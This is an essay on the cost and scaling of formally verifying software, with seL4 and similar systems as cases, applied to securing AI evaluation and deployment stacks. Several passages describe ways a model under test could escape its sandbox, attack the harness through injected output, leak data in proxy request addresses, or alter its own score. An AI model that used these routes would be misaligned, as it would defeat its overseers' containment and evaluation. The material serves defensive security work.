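# What the cost of verified software implies for provably secure AI evaluation infrastructure

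## What would have to be proved, and about which software?

Formal verification means proving, with mathematics that a computer checks, that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. Research groups have used it on operating-system kernels, compilers and other programs in which a single error can do great harm, and several published how many years of work the proofs took. The labor required kept the method rare in industry. In 2026, proofs written by AI systems began to appear at much lower reported cost, so more organizations may be able to afford formal verification.

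AI laboratories are an obvious candidate for verified software. They test new models by letting them run commands on real computers, sometimes to find out how well the models can break into computer systems, and later serve the same models to customers. The evaluation stack is the software that runs a model under test, confines it, connects it to tools and scores it. The deployment stack is the software that serves a model to users and protects its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. An exploitable flaw in either stack could let a model escape or let an intruder steal the weights. A proof could rule out such flaws in the software around the model, but it would establish nothing about how the model itself behaves.

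### A specification for sorting

A first attempt at specifying a function that sorts a list of whole numbers might require that, for any two positions i and j in the output, with i before j, the number at i is no larger than the number at j. This doesn't fully define sorting, because it doesn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. The University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification*, a teaching slide, gives a program that ignores the numbers in its input and fills the list with 1, 2, 3 and so on. Given 7, 7, 2, it returns 1, 2, 3. The output is in order, so the program meets the specification, and this would be easy to prove.

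The missing clause requires the output to contain the same elements as the input. *Sorting*, a set of course notes from the University of Maryland, says that every number must occur as often in the output as in the input. Course notes from Pomona College instead require the output to be a permutation of the input. Either version is enough for plain numbers. Someone who sorts log entries by date may also want entries with the same date to keep their original order, which takes another clause. No tool can determine whether a specification is complete, because that depends on what people will use the program for.

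Once the specification is fixed, the proof follows the structure of the code. Insertion sort takes the first element off the list, sorts the rest by the same method and inserts the element where it belongs. An empty list is already sorted. If the rest is sorted correctly and inserting an element into a sorted list keeps it sorted, then the whole list ends up sorted. This argument covers lists of every length, which no number of tests could do.

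There are two kinds of tools for writing down such arguments. In a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, a person builds the proof step by step and a small core program checks each step against the rules of logic. An automated verifier, such as Dafny or Verus, takes the program and its specification and uses a solver for most of the steps. In Dafny (2023), a programming language designed for verification, the programmer writes the specification as annotations in the code. In the Maryland notes, Dafny proves the fact about inserting one element without any hints. For the fact about the whole sort, the programmer has to point it to the same statement for the shorter list and to the fact about inserting.

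The solver saves labour, but it does not work everywhere. *seL4*, the paper on the first operating-system kernel to receive a full proof of its code, explains that a proof assistant was chosen because the method, though it needs human creativity, is not limited to particular properties or to systems with few possible states. Heiser (2026), one of that kernel's designers, describes the work as mostly manual in a later article also titled *seL4*. The later article also reports that early trials suggest automated verifiers can handle components of fewer than 500 lines, provided the kernel underneath keeps those components apart.

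A checker verifies the steps of a proof mechanically, whichever tool wrote them. Once the checker accepts a proof by an AI system, that proof is as good as one by a person, as long as the specification is the one people wanted.

### From memory safety to security

The properties one might prove can be roughly ordered, with memory safety as the most basic. A memory-safe program never reads or writes memory it should not. The classic violation is a buffer overflow, in which a program copies a message into a space too small for it and the excess overwrites neighbouring data. An attacker who chooses the message carefully can then run their own code. Some programming languages prevent most such errors without any proof by hand. The developers of gVisor, an open-source sandbox for untrusted code, wrote it in Go, one of these languages, and think this removes the largest class of vulnerabilities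 in a typical virtual-machine setup.

A memory-safe program can still do the wrong thing. Suppose a proxy should pass only requests for addresses that begin with /public/. If it checks the address against that rule before resolving "..", which means "go up one level", it will let through a request for /public/../private without any memory error.

Functional correctness excludes that error, provided the specification describes what the proxy should do with "..". A functionally correct program does everything its specification prescribes, for every input, and is also memory-safe. The seL4 developers list what this rules out in their kernel: buffer overflows, injected code, calls that never return, and unchecked arguments from user programs. But *seL4* also states that the proof "does not mean that seL4 is secure for all purposes", because "secure" first needs a formal definition, which depends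 on the application.

Security properties supply that definition. *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2020) describes the three that the project later proved. Confidentiality means that the kernel lets no program read or infer data without explicit permission to read it. Integrity means that it lets no program modify data without explicit permission to write it. Availability means that no program can stop another from using resources the other has a right to. The team proved these properties about the specification, and the proof of functional correctness extends them to the code. They hold only if the system is configured correctly.

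Software has an exploitable flaw if an adversary can supply an input that lets them do something the owner meant to forbid. Ruling out every such input requires the strongest kind of proof, which shows that the forbidden action cannot happen in the running code. For a kernel, this requires proving functional correctness first, because the kernel's parts depend on one another so heavily that almost any error might break isolation. A component with a narrower job may not need a proof of full functional correctness. For a network filter, it could be enough to prove that no request leaves for an address off the list, without proving that the filter's error messages make sense. Memory safety alone is not enough for either the kernel or the filter.

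### An evaluation stack as one test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, maintains Inspect, an open-source framework for such tests. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, describes the part that confines the model. The institute built the toolkit because existing sandboxes were too narrow. Some ran Python code safely but gave the agent no access to files or the internet. UK AISI has helped its American counterpart and the evaluators METR and Apollo Research to adopt the toolkit.

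A common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find a secret string somewhere on a computer. An example in the UK AISI documentation is about twenty lines long. It specifies a file of challenges, an agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, a tool for shell commands, a scoring rule and a sandbox. The sandbox accounts for most of the software involved, though the example specifies it with the single word "docker".

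When the test starts, Inspect creates a fresh container, copies in the files for this one challenge and runs a setup script. The agent harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, then prompts the model for its next action. The model runs elsewhere and returns, say, a command to list a directory. Inspect runs outside the container and sends the command in. The harness passes the output back to the model, and the loop repeats. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, the framework's reference page, the code for tools, agents and scorers runs in Inspect's own process, and only the work that code explicitly sends to the container runs there.

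The model controls the text sent along that return path. The institute expects that agents may one day use injection attacks from inside the sandbox to reach Inspect's Python code, and says it is considering countermeasures.

The isolation layer keeps the command inside. An ordinary container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with its host machine. Programs make requests to the kernel through system calls, and the gVisor developers describe a program in such a container as "only one system call away from host compromise". A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the only way out is through a limited set of events that the hypervisor handles. However, it requires memory to be set aside in advance and a second kernel to be started. gVisor falls between the two. It reimplements the Linux system calls in an ordinary program, so an attacker would have to break both that program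 and the real kernel. Inspect's toolkit offers Docker containers for simple tests, Kubernetes clusters for more complex environments and Proxmox virtual machines for high-risk ones.

Much of the security depends on configuration rather than code. Inspect's automatically generated settings disable the container's network access, but a settings file supplied by the user replaces all of those defaults, and Docker's own default allows outbound internet access. Someone who writes such a file only to raise the memory limit, and omits the line that disables the network, therefore gives the model internet access. Inspect does not allow a container to write to folders on the host unless the user overrides this restriction, because an agent could rewrite the settings file to give later tests more privileges. It does not check whether the latest security updates are installed. *The seL4 verification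 project*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, notes that correct components are not enough if the configuration and the connections between them are wrong.

Some tests need internet access, if only to install software packages, and their traffic should pass through an egress gateway. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs its tests on Hawk, a platform built on Inspect. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a strict mode in which traffic from a sandbox can go through a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy admits only hosts named in the evaluation's settings. By default, it accepts only request types meant for fetching data rather than sending it, and it resolves any ".." in an address before checking the address against its rules. METR warns that this restricts the request type but not the data that an address or header can carry. A model could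 put stolen data in the address it requests, and even a fully verified proxy would forward the request, because the specification permits it.

Credentials stay outside the sandbox too. In Hawk, the runner (the process that contains the harness) makes all calls to the model with a short-lived token. The sandbox contains no key for the model and no address for the model gateway. If a test needs a login for an outside service, the proxy can add it to the outgoing request, but a web page that echoes request headers would reveal the login to the agent. The runner's internet connection is open because the runner has to install packages and reach the model, so a flaw in it could defeat much of the other protection.

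The grader comes at the end and consists of the code and data that turn the model's behaviour into a score. In the capture-the-flag example, it only checks whether the answer contains the secret string. Other graders hold reference solutions or hidden tests, and Hawk can put those in a container with no network, which the runner reaches by a separate route. Logs record what happened. Hawk's proxy logs the requests it forwards, but it can lose records.

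For evaluation infrastructure, it seems right to count the grader and the logs as part of security, because a model that changes its own score has defeated the evaluation without leaving its container. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) also include them in *AI Sandboxes*. They treat a sandbox as an experiment that has to yield evidence, and their list of threats includes attacks that corrupt the apparatus or its records.

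### What a deployment stack contains

Serving a model to customers requires more software. The inference server loads the weights into the memory of specialised processors and computes the answers, often for many customers in the same batch. Weight storage holds the weight files and releases them to the machines that need them. The customer-facing interface checks each customer's identity, applies limits and passes requests on. If the product is an agent that runs code for the customer, serving it also requires the sandbox and the egress gateway.

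The secrets differ from those of an evaluation. A laboratory wants to keep its weights from leaking and one customer's text from reaching another customer. The table describes in plain words what a proof about each component would have to show, though real specifications would be much longer.

| Component | Statement to prove |
|---|---|
| Agent harness | No output from the sandbox can make the harness run code or use a tool that the task does not grant |
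| Isolation layer | Code in the sandbox can read and change only the memory, files and devices assigned to it |
| Egress gateway | No traffic leaves except to the listed hosts and in the listed forms |
| Credential handling | No key enters memory that the sandbox can read |
| Grader | The score depends only on the model's submission and the reference answers, and the sandbox can change neither the answers nor the score |
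| Logs | Every action leaves a record that nothing in the sandbox can alter |
| Inference server | No customer receives data from another customer's request |
| Weight storage | Weights go only to machines on an approved list |
| Customer-facing interface | Each request carries the rights of the customer who sent it and no others |

### The trusted computing base

A laboratory would have to prove things only about its trusted computing base (TCB), the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. The TCB's size matters because longer code tends to contain more errors. Heiser puts the Linux kernel at about 20 million lines of code and seL4 at about 10,000. A rule of thumb that Heiser cites elsewhere, one to three bugs per thousand lines, would give Linux between 20,000 and 60,000 bugs. Much of Linux consists of drivers that any one machine never loads, so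 an attacker can reach only part of the code. That part is still far larger than the roughly 10,000 lines of C for which the seL4 developers declared full verification feasible.

One claim to prove is that nothing a model does in an Inspect container can affect the host. With Docker, the TCB for this claim includes the processor, the host's Linux kernel, the container software, the settings file and the Inspect process that reads the output. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, the documentation of a commercial sandboxing service, confirms that a flaw in the container runtime or the host kernel could let a process escape. METR explains to its users that code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it. The software inside the container is outside the TCB, because the claim should hold even if the model gains full administrator rights there, as it may well do.

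Moving the test to a Proxmox virtual machine leaves the TCB about the same size, because Proxmox's hypervisor is part of a Linux kernel, but it reduces the part of the TCB that an attacker can reach. Shrinking the TCB itself requires a small kernel, such as seL4, underneath the virtual machines. seL4 gives each virtual machine its own copy of the software that imitates hardware devices. Heiser argues that this copy doesn't need to be verified because it cannot break isolation.

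The trusted computing base (TCB) depends on the guarantee. If the guarantee is that a score is right, the TCB also includes the grader, its reference answers and the whole harness.

The model is on neither list. The only assumption the seL4 proof makes about user programs is that they may do anything to the memory they can reach, so it covers benign, buggy and malicious programs. A verified isolation layer would therefore contain a model equally well whether it was hostile or friendly, but the proof gives no reason to think the model is friendly. METR makes this distinction for its own platform. Network isolation limits where an agent can go, and for control over what the agent does there, METR points users to human approval of individual actions.

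### Three kinds of cost

The most visible effort in verifying software is building the proof, which includes writing the specification and often redesigning the program to make a proof possible. Groups usually report this effort in person-years, where one person-year is one person working full-time for a year.

The proof also has to stay valid. It applies to one exact version of the code, and a change of a few lines can break it. The seL4 project accepts a change to its main version only if the proofs still pass or someone updates them. An operating-system kernel can change slowly, but if developers revise an agent harness every week, maintaining its proof could easily cost more than producing it.

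Finally, verified software can be slower because designers simplify a program to make it provable. The proof itself does not affect speed, since it does not run with the program. The seL4 developers switched off interrupts during most kernel operations and confined their proof to a single processor, and Heiser reports that in 2026 the proof still applies only to a single-core configuration. For a laboratory whose servers have dozens of cores, that restriction may matter more than a slowdown of a few per cent on each operation. Isolation also slows programs down whether or not it is verified, so a verified virtual machine should be compared with an unverified one rather than with a bare container.

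## What did the large verified systems cost to build?

The developers of seL4 published their effort task by task, giving the fullest account of the effort a large proof takes. The table compares seL4 with seven other pieces of verified software. Most of the line counts come from microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on Heiser's blog. In it, Heiser corrects a comparison from a published paper that he doesn't name, using sizes its authors supplied. He has a stake in the result because the paper had made seL4's proof look like the least efficient of six.

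| System | Subject of the proof | Code | Specification | Proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | Operating-system kernel | 8,500–8,700 | 4,900 | 165,000 | 11, or 20.5 with tools and specifications |
| CompCert (first version) | C compiler | 5,900 | 4,200 | 32,000 | 3 |
| CertiKOS (multi-core version) | Operating-system kernel | 6,500 | 1,400 | 95,000 | 2 |
| SeKVM | Core of a hypervisor | 3,800 | 1,700 | 24,000 | – |
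| Ironclad | Applications, drivers and cryptography | 7,000 | 3,500 | 33,000 | 3 |
| BilbyFS | Two operations of a file system | 500 | – | 7,500 | 0.3 |
| Unnamed Rust system, smaller | Systems software | 500 | 600 | 5,000 | – |
| Unnamed Rust system, larger | Systems software | 4,600 | 2,300 | 11,000 | – |

Sizes are in lines, and a dash marks a figure that Heiser does not give.

### seL4

When the team finished its main proof in July 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C (Heiser counts 8,500) and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covers 7,500 of the lines of C, but not the assembly code or the code that starts the kernel.

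The proof connects the C code to two specifications. The abstract specification, 4,900 lines long, describes what each kernel operation does. For example, the scheduler chooses any program that is ready to run. The detailed specification is 13,000 lines long and includes the order in which the scheduler searches its queues. A tool generated it from a working prototype written in the functional programming language Haskell. The original paper, *seL4*, reports that the proof that the detailed specification agrees with the abstract one took 110,000 lines and eight person-years. The proof that the C code agrees with the detailed specification took 55,000 lines and three person-years. Together they make up the 165,000 lines and 11 person-years in the table.

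About 80 per cent of the work on the larger proof went into invariants, facts that stay true whatever the kernel does. One is that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. The team proved about 80 invariants, and for each one had to show that no kernel operation breaks it.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) adds nine person-years for tools and libraries, including a framework for reasoning about C in the proof assistant. The two specifications took seven months, which brings the proof to 20.5 person-years. Designing, writing and testing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years, for a total of 22.7. Klein's earlier paper, *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, gives a higher total of around 25 person-years, which includes exploratory work and models that the team never used in the proof. It puts the verification of the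 kernel itself at about 12 person-years.

None of these totals comes from timesheets. Klein and colleagues describe their figures for the main proof as rough, conservative estimates. They counted each person's effort week by week only for some later tasks.

Those later tasks included proving the security properties, which a sandbox would need. Integrity took 7.4 person-months and confidentiality 40.7. The team saved effort by proving both about the short abstract specification. It estimated that proving confidentiality directly about the C code would have taken at least another 20 person-years. But nearly half the work on confidentiality went into removing choices from the abstract specification and repairing the older proofs. The team had to remove those choices because a specification that lets the scheduler pick any program also allows a pick that depends on a secret.

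The team spent two more person-years proving that the compiled machine code matches the C code. They spent another two on a formal language for describing which program may access what, and five months on a faster route for messages between programs. In total, the kernel and its proofs had taken about 31 person-years by 2014.

### How people misquote seL4

Other researchers often sum up the verification of seL4 as 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code. Heiser objects on his blog, microkerneldude, that the 20 person-years include work on reusable libraries and the 200,000 lines include machine-generated proofs. He gives 11 person-years and 165,000 lines for the kernel alone.

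Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, on the seL4 team's own website, adds to the confusion by describing all 200,000 lines as manually written. The original paper attributes the extra 35,000 lines to frameworks, libraries and generated proofs together, so people probably wrote only some of them.

A worse mix-up combines figures from different years. *Designing Systems for Push-Button Verification* (Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and Wang, 2017), which presents a more automated method, listed seL4 at 480,000 lines of proof and 11 person-years as an example of how laborious proofs can be. But the 11 person-years covers only the original proof, while 480,000 lines is the size of the whole collection in 2014, after the seL4 team had added the security proofs and much else. Together, the two figures imply that one person produced about 44,000 lines of proof a year, but the rate for the original proof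 was 15,000.

A 2012 article claimed that developing a system this way costs about 25 times as much as developing one with no verification or testing. Toby (2015), a member of the seL4 team, suggested on the project's mailing list that the claim came from combining the total of 25 person-years with an old rule that one person can write a simple kernel in a year. Toby recommended using the 2014 paper instead.

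The right figure for a laboratory to use depends on what it wants to verify. The tools for verifying a conventional C program already exist, so 11 person-years is the fairer comparison. For software that runs on AI chips, someone might first have to build a formal model of the chip and libraries for reasoning about it, in which case 20 person-years is closer.

### The other systems

CompCert translates C programs into machine instructions, and its main theorem is that the translated program behaves as the original does. *ProofPeer* (Obua, Fleuriot and colleagues, 2014) reports that one to three people worked on CompCert between 2005 and 2008, compared with 17 people for seL4. The first version took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in Rocq. The compiler's algorithms make up 14 per cent of those lines, definitions of the programming languages 10 per cent, and the proof the rest.

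CompCert took about half a person-year per thousand lines of compiler, against 1.3 for seL4, excluding the work of building seL4's tools. A compiler is easier to divide up. CompCert works in a series of passes, each with its own specification and proof of 1,500 to 3,000 lines. The developers also saved work on the algorithm that assigns a program's variables to the processor's registers. It is hard to prove correct, so they left it unverified and proved a small checker that rejects wrong assignments. An evaluation stack could use the same method wherever an answer is easier to check than to compute.

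CompCert also shows that effort figures need dates. Its designer reported 50,000 lines and four person-years in *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011). By 2018 the totals had reached about 100,000 lines and six person-years, according to the Hasp Project's lecture slides, *Formal Verification of Compilers*.

Of the large verified systems, CertiKOS is the one whose effort is hardest to predict from seL4's. Its multi-core version runs on several processor cores at once, which makes proofs much harder and which seL4's proof does not cover. Yet the CertiKOS developers report only two person-years for 6,500 lines of C and assembly. An earlier single-core version took one person-year for 3,000 lines, and they spent half a person-year each on security and on interrupts. They built the kernel in many thin layers and proved each layer on top of the one below.

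Heiser responds that kernels said to resemble seL4 at lower cost always simplify something important. CertiKOS's specification is 1,400 lines and seL4's is 4,900, which gives his claim some support. But specifications in different languages are hard to compare, and Heiser is defending a competing system. The figure of two person-years may also leave out earlier work that the multi-core version reused. I would not use the gap in effort to measure the two methods' efficiency.

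SeKVM would interest an AI laboratory most, because it is based on the Linux hypervisor, and hypervisors already isolate many virtual machines. Its developers moved the security-critical part into a small core of 3,800 lines of code and verified that core with 24,000 lines of proof.

Ironclad used Dafny, an automated verifier, to verify several applications, their cryptographic libraries, and a driver for a security chip. This took about three person-years for 7,000 lines of code. Ironclad was built on an existing verified kernel, Verve, whose proof covered only type and memory safety. It therefore avoided the part of seL4 that took the most effort, but its guarantees depend on a less thoroughly verified kernel.

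The seL4 group built BilbyFS, a file system for flash memory, in an attempt to lower its costs. The group wrote it in Cogent, a language whose compiler produces C code and a proof that the C matches the Cogent program, so people only have to prove things about the shorter Cogent program. In *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016), Heiser reports 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, against 1.4 for seL4. The group had verified only two operations, totalling 500 lines, which at that rate took about four person-months. Heiser warns against reading too much into such small pieces.

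The two Rust systems are the most recent in the table. Their developers used Verus, an automated verifier for Rust. In the published comparison, the larger one has 7.5 lines of proof per line of code, but the sizes Heiser later obtained give a ratio of about 2.3. Some of Heiser's figures update those in the paper, so the two ratios may describe different versions of the system.

Apart from seL4 and the two Rust systems, four of the five remaining systems took 0.3 to 0.6 person-years per thousand lines of code, and there is no effort figure here for the fifth, SeKVM. The seL4 proof took 1.3 person-years per thousand lines, or 2.4 with its tools and specifications, which is eight times the lowest figure. The amount of proof one person produced in a year also varied, from about 11,000 lines for CompCert and Ironclad to more than 47,000 for CertiKOS. Nobody could forecast the effort a new project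 needs from its number of lines with much confidence.

### The price of a line

Dollar figures exist mainly for seL4, and all of them come from people who worked on it.

| Source | Work included | Person-years | Dollars per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein | Whole project, with unused models | 25 | 700 |
| Klein | Verification of the kernel only | 12 | under 350 |
| Klein | Forecast for a similar project | 8–10 | about 230 |
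| Klein and colleagues | Kernel, tools and main proof | 22.7 | 362 |
| Klein and colleagues | Forecast for a similar kernel with proof | 8 | 127 |
| Klein and colleagues | Security proofs | 4.1 | 78 |

The estimated cost of the whole project fell from $700 a line in the earlier paper to $362 in the later one, mostly because the later paper used a lower cost per person-year. The estimated effort fell by less than a tenth. Multiplying the cost per line by 8,700 lines and dividing by the person-years gives about $240,000 per person-year for the earlier paper and $140,000 for the later one. At the earlier rate, the later paper's 22.7 person-years would have cost about $640 a line. A laboratory would do better to multiply the person-years by its own salaries.

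The often-quoted range of $200 to $400 a line for verified software comes from *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014), a white paper by members of the seL4 team and employees of General Dynamics, a defence contractor. General Dynamics sold a kernel from the same family as seL4 and planned to build products on seL4 itself, and the white paper urges certification bodies to demand formal verification for critical systems. The $200 is a forecast for repeating the work. The team's actual spending, including the security proofs, adds up to $440 a line, which is above the quoted range.

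Heiser's 2016 post on microkerneldude gives the cost as under $400 a line, excluding the one-off investment in tools. But the 2014 paper's figure of $362 a line includes the tools, and would be about $220 without them.

### Cheaper than certification?

The seL4 team likes to compare its costs with those of software built to the Common Criteria, an international standard for judging the security of products. The standard has seven levels of assurance, from EAL1 to EAL7. The team cites a rule of thumb that software at EAL6 costs $1,000 a line, and concludes that its own proof gave more assurance for less money. Trustworthy Systems calculates that a kernel the size of seL4 would have cost around $8.7 million with a conventional process.

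The rule of thumb has a weak basis. Klein takes it from Hart (2004), *SDR Security Threats in an Open Source World*. Hart worked for Green Hills Software, which sells the INTEGRITY operating system, and was arguing that military radios should not run Linux. Hart mentions that INTEGRITY had been validated to the highest aviation-safety standard and was being certified to EAL6 or EAL7, then puts the costs of "such validations" at close to $1,000 a line. Hart doesn't explain which of the two the figure refers to. A high cost per line also suited Hart's argument, because Linux has many more lines to validate.

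Hart was writing about validation, but Potts and colleagues later described the $1,000 a line as the price of designing, implementing and certifying a system, and Heiser did much the same in 2016. If Hart's figure covered validation alone, the full price of a conventional system would be higher and seL4 would look even better. If it mostly reflected the aviation work, it would be weak evidence about costs under the Common Criteria. The seL4 team's first paper on the proof gave the figure as $10,000 a line, which Klein and colleagues later called an embarrassing typo.

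Klein concedes that the comparison is "not entirely fair". The Common Criteria mostly deal with security properties, while the seL4 proof established functional correctness, and verification is only one part of certification. But Klein argues that functional correctness is at least as hard to prove as a particular security property, and that verification is the most expensive part. That seems reasonable, though the seL4 figure still excludes evaluators' fees and the cost of the documents they require. The evidence supports only the claim that a proof of a small kernel can cost about as much per line as the strictest conventional assurance, and perhaps less.

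Few AI laboratories would put their sandboxes through EAL6, however. Their alternative to verified software would be ordinary, well-tested software. Heiser compares seL4 with Pistachio, an unverified kernel that a group in Karlsruhe built in similar circumstances, and finds that seL4 cost only two to three times as much.

How much more verified software costs than ordinary software depends heavily on which figures are compared. Pistachio took about six person-years. The seL4 kernel and its proof took 13.7 without the tools, which is 2.3 times as much, and 22.7 with them, nearly four times as much. A tool that estimates effort from the number of lines gives four person-years for an ordinary version of seL4, and on that basis Klein and colleagues call their forecast of eight person-years for a repeat "only twice" the normal cost. Three years later, *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick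 and colleagues, 2017), by much the same group, described verification as about five times as expensive as good conventional engineering.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, so the proof multiplied the effort by about six, or by ten counting the work on tools. This exaggerates the difference, because an unverified seL4 would have needed more debugging. Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof found another 144, some of which could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Heiser similarly notes that Pistachio's six person-years don't include the work of finding bugs later.

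For planning, I would use a factor of about five as the central estimate and treat two as the seL4 team's own target. The forecast of eight person-years assumed the same methods, and the team's later estimate was less favourable.

### Who did the work, and on what

The people in these projects had unusual skills and had often invented the methods they used. In *Proof Engineering*, Klein (2016) described such verifications as still big research results that take several person-years or even person-decades. A laboratory that hired ordinary programmers would need to train them first, and no figure in the table includes that training. Isabelle experts are also hard to hire at short notice, whatever the salary.

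The programs were small, and in most cases their developers designed them for the proof. The seL4 team avoided several common features of C because its tools could not handle them. Its first large proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the detailed one, roughly half of them only to make the proof easier. Klein and colleagues consider this freedom to make changes essential to finishing in the available time. Someone verifying an existing agent harness without rewriting it would not have that freedom.

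Klein expected in 2010 that, optimistically, the techniques might reach hundreds of thousands of lines within a few years if the code was suitably structured. No system in the table comes close to that size. The number of lines is only part of the obstacle, because effort does not grow in proportion to size.

The table also leaves out projects that failed, so it makes verification look more predictable than it is. In the 1970s, a group at UCLA spent five person-years on a secure version of Unix and completed 90 per cent of the specification but only 20 per cent of the proofs about the code. Later, the Verisoft XT project tried to prove the functional correctness of Hyper-V, Microsoft's commercial hypervisor. An AI laboratory would want a similar proof about isolation software that many customers already use. Klein and colleagues report that the project abandoned the attempt and demonstrated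 some of its techniques on a small, idealised hypervisor instead.

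## How does proof effort grow with size and with change?

To budget for a proof, a laboratory needs to estimate the work from the size of the program. A common measure is the proof-to-code ratio, which is lines of proof divided by lines of program proved. At 20 lines of proof per line of code, a program of 2,000 lines would need 40,000 lines of proof. The ratio is easy to apply but is a poor predictor of effort, and the alternative that researchers have proposed works well only in some cases.

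### What is wrong with the ratio

The paper that Heiser criticised on microkerneldude in April 2025 gave proof-to-code ratios of 20 for seL4, 15 for CertiKOS, 7 for SeKVM and 5 for Ironclad. On those figures, the later SeKVM and Ironclad projects needed about a third and a quarter as much proof as seL4 for the same amount of code.

Heiser objects that the ratio leaves out how much each team proved. For a sorting function, one team might prove only that the output is in order, while another also proves that it contains the same numbers as the input. The code is the same, but the second team's specification and proof are longer, so the team that proved less has the better ratio.

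The length of the code distorts the ratio too. Some sorting algorithms take far more code than others to meet the same specification. If a longer program needs only a slightly longer proof, it gets the better ratio.

Comparing proof-to-code ratios also makes sense only if proofs grow in proportion to code. If proof size instead grew with the square of code size, a program twice as long would need four times the proof and have twice the ratio, even if both teams worked equally well. seL4 has the most code and the longest specification of the six systems compared, so its ratio would then be high even if its team were as efficient as the others. Heiser concludes that the ratio is meaningless and that specification size is a better guide to effort than code size.

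### The square of the statement

The evidence for a quadratic law comes from *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015). They studied 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate facts from which people build a large proof, in six projects with about 215,000 lines of proof in total. Four were parts of the seL4 proof, and the other two were the largest software proofs in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of work in Isabelle.

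The size of a lemma's statement was the number of definitions it depended on, counting once each defined term in the statement, each term in those definitions, and so on. The size of a proof was the number of lines needed to state and prove the lemma, including the lines of every other lemma it relied on in the same project. *Automation for Proof Engineering* (Matichuk, 2018) gives an example in which one lemma takes 11 lines and a second takes 3 but relies on the first, so the second has a proof size of 14.

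Counting definitions overstates the size of some lemmas, which mention the whole specification of the kernel but state something general that would hold for any specification. In the confidentiality proof, a cluster of lemmas had around 2,000 definitions each but very short proofs. The researchers therefore also calculated an idealised size, which leaves out every definition that the proof never uses. For confidentiality, this raised R², which is 1 when a curve fits the data perfectly, from 0.15 to 0.73.

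The table gives the results using the idealised size. I calculated the last column by putting the size of each project's main theorem into the curve the researchers fitted to that project's lemmas.

| Project | Definitions in main theorem | Actual lines of proof | R² | Lines according to the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, invariants | 949 | 32,214 | 0.94 | 35,000 |
| seL4, agreement of the two specifications | 1,746 | 67,856 | 0.80 | 57,000 |
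| seL4, integrity | 1,083 | 8,116 | 0.89 | 6,100 |
| seL4, confidentiality | 1,323 | 19,579 | 0.73 | 9,200 |
| Dialect of Java | 453 | 39,821 | 0.69 | 17,000 |
| Solver for logical formulas | 57 | 21,788 | 0.80 | 9,200 |

Quadratic curves fitted much better than straight lines or exponential curves, and adding a cubic term hardly helped. Quadratic growth is also plausible because every operation of a kernel has to preserve every invariant. With 10 operations and 10 invariants, there are 100 facts to prove. If new features double both numbers, there are 400.

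The curves fit well across thousands of lemmas, but a project manager only needs to know the length of the main theorem's proof. In three of the six projects, the curve predicts less than half that proof's actual length. The 15,018 lemmas are also far from independent measurements, because the size of a main theorem's proof includes the lines of the lemmas it depends on. Nobody can calculate the idealised size until the proof is finished, although Klein and colleagues suggest that an experienced person could exclude the obviously irrelevant definitions beforehand.

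The curves also differ greatly. The coefficient of the squared term is 0.006 for seL4's integrity proof and 4.1 for the solver, almost 700 times as large. Even among the four parts of seL4, it varies by a factor of seven.

In *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues repeated the analysis on the whole archive, which then held 215 entries. The quadratic curve had an R² above 0.7 for about 50 entries and between 0.5 and 0.7 for another 50. Most of the best fits were in software verification, which is encouraging here, but the multiplier among those ranged from 0.07 to 21.29. In one project that defined a formal language, nearly every lemma mentioned the same huge definition, so long and short proofs had statements of almost the same size. The researchers concluded that statement size alone is not enough to estimate proof size.

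Matichuk accepts that no universal law is possible. A short program could check Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove, while a program of 100,000 complicated lines is trivial to verify if its main function returns immediately. Matichuk expects most real software to lie between these extremes, where the work is mainly checking each property against the whole program. That seems right for a proxy or a credential store, which contain little deep mathematics.

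### From lines of proof to person-years

Proof length is useful for budgeting only if it tracks labour. *Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) compared effort in person-weeks with lines of proof for nine projects connected with seL4, and found strong linear relationships both for projects and for individual people. Klein and colleagues report an R² of 0.91 for the total effort and final size of projects. For 24 single contributions, R² was 0.93, but the slope was noticeably different.

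Published totals for seL4 fit this pattern. The two main parts of the original proof averaged about 14,000 and 18,000 lines per person-year. The integrity proof was 10,500 lines long and took 7.4 person-months, a rate of 17,000 lines per person-year. But all these figures come from one group using one proof assistant. CertiKOS's developers produced about three times as many lines per person-year, so a laboratory would have to measure its own rate.

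The seL4 researchers also compared the length of each kernel call's specification with the length of its C code. The two rise together, with a correlation of 0.92 for the abstract specification and 0.95 for the detailed one. Function points, a standard measure of software size based on requirements, had almost no relationship to code length.

If all three findings hold, doubling the code doubles the specification, which quadruples both the proof and the effort. Matichuk warns that a program of 100,000 lines would then probably need tens of millions of lines of proof, compared with 500,000 for everything proved about seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of code. At 15,000 lines of proof per person-year, 50 million lines would take more than 3,000 person-years.

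This reasoning is weak at one step, because one study measured specifications in lines, another measured statements in definitions, and nobody has shown that the two measures agree. Klein and colleagues therefore describe a predictive model as an open problem. Trustworthy Systems' research page, *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, still lists among its challenges how to tell the size of a proof from a specification and a correct program.

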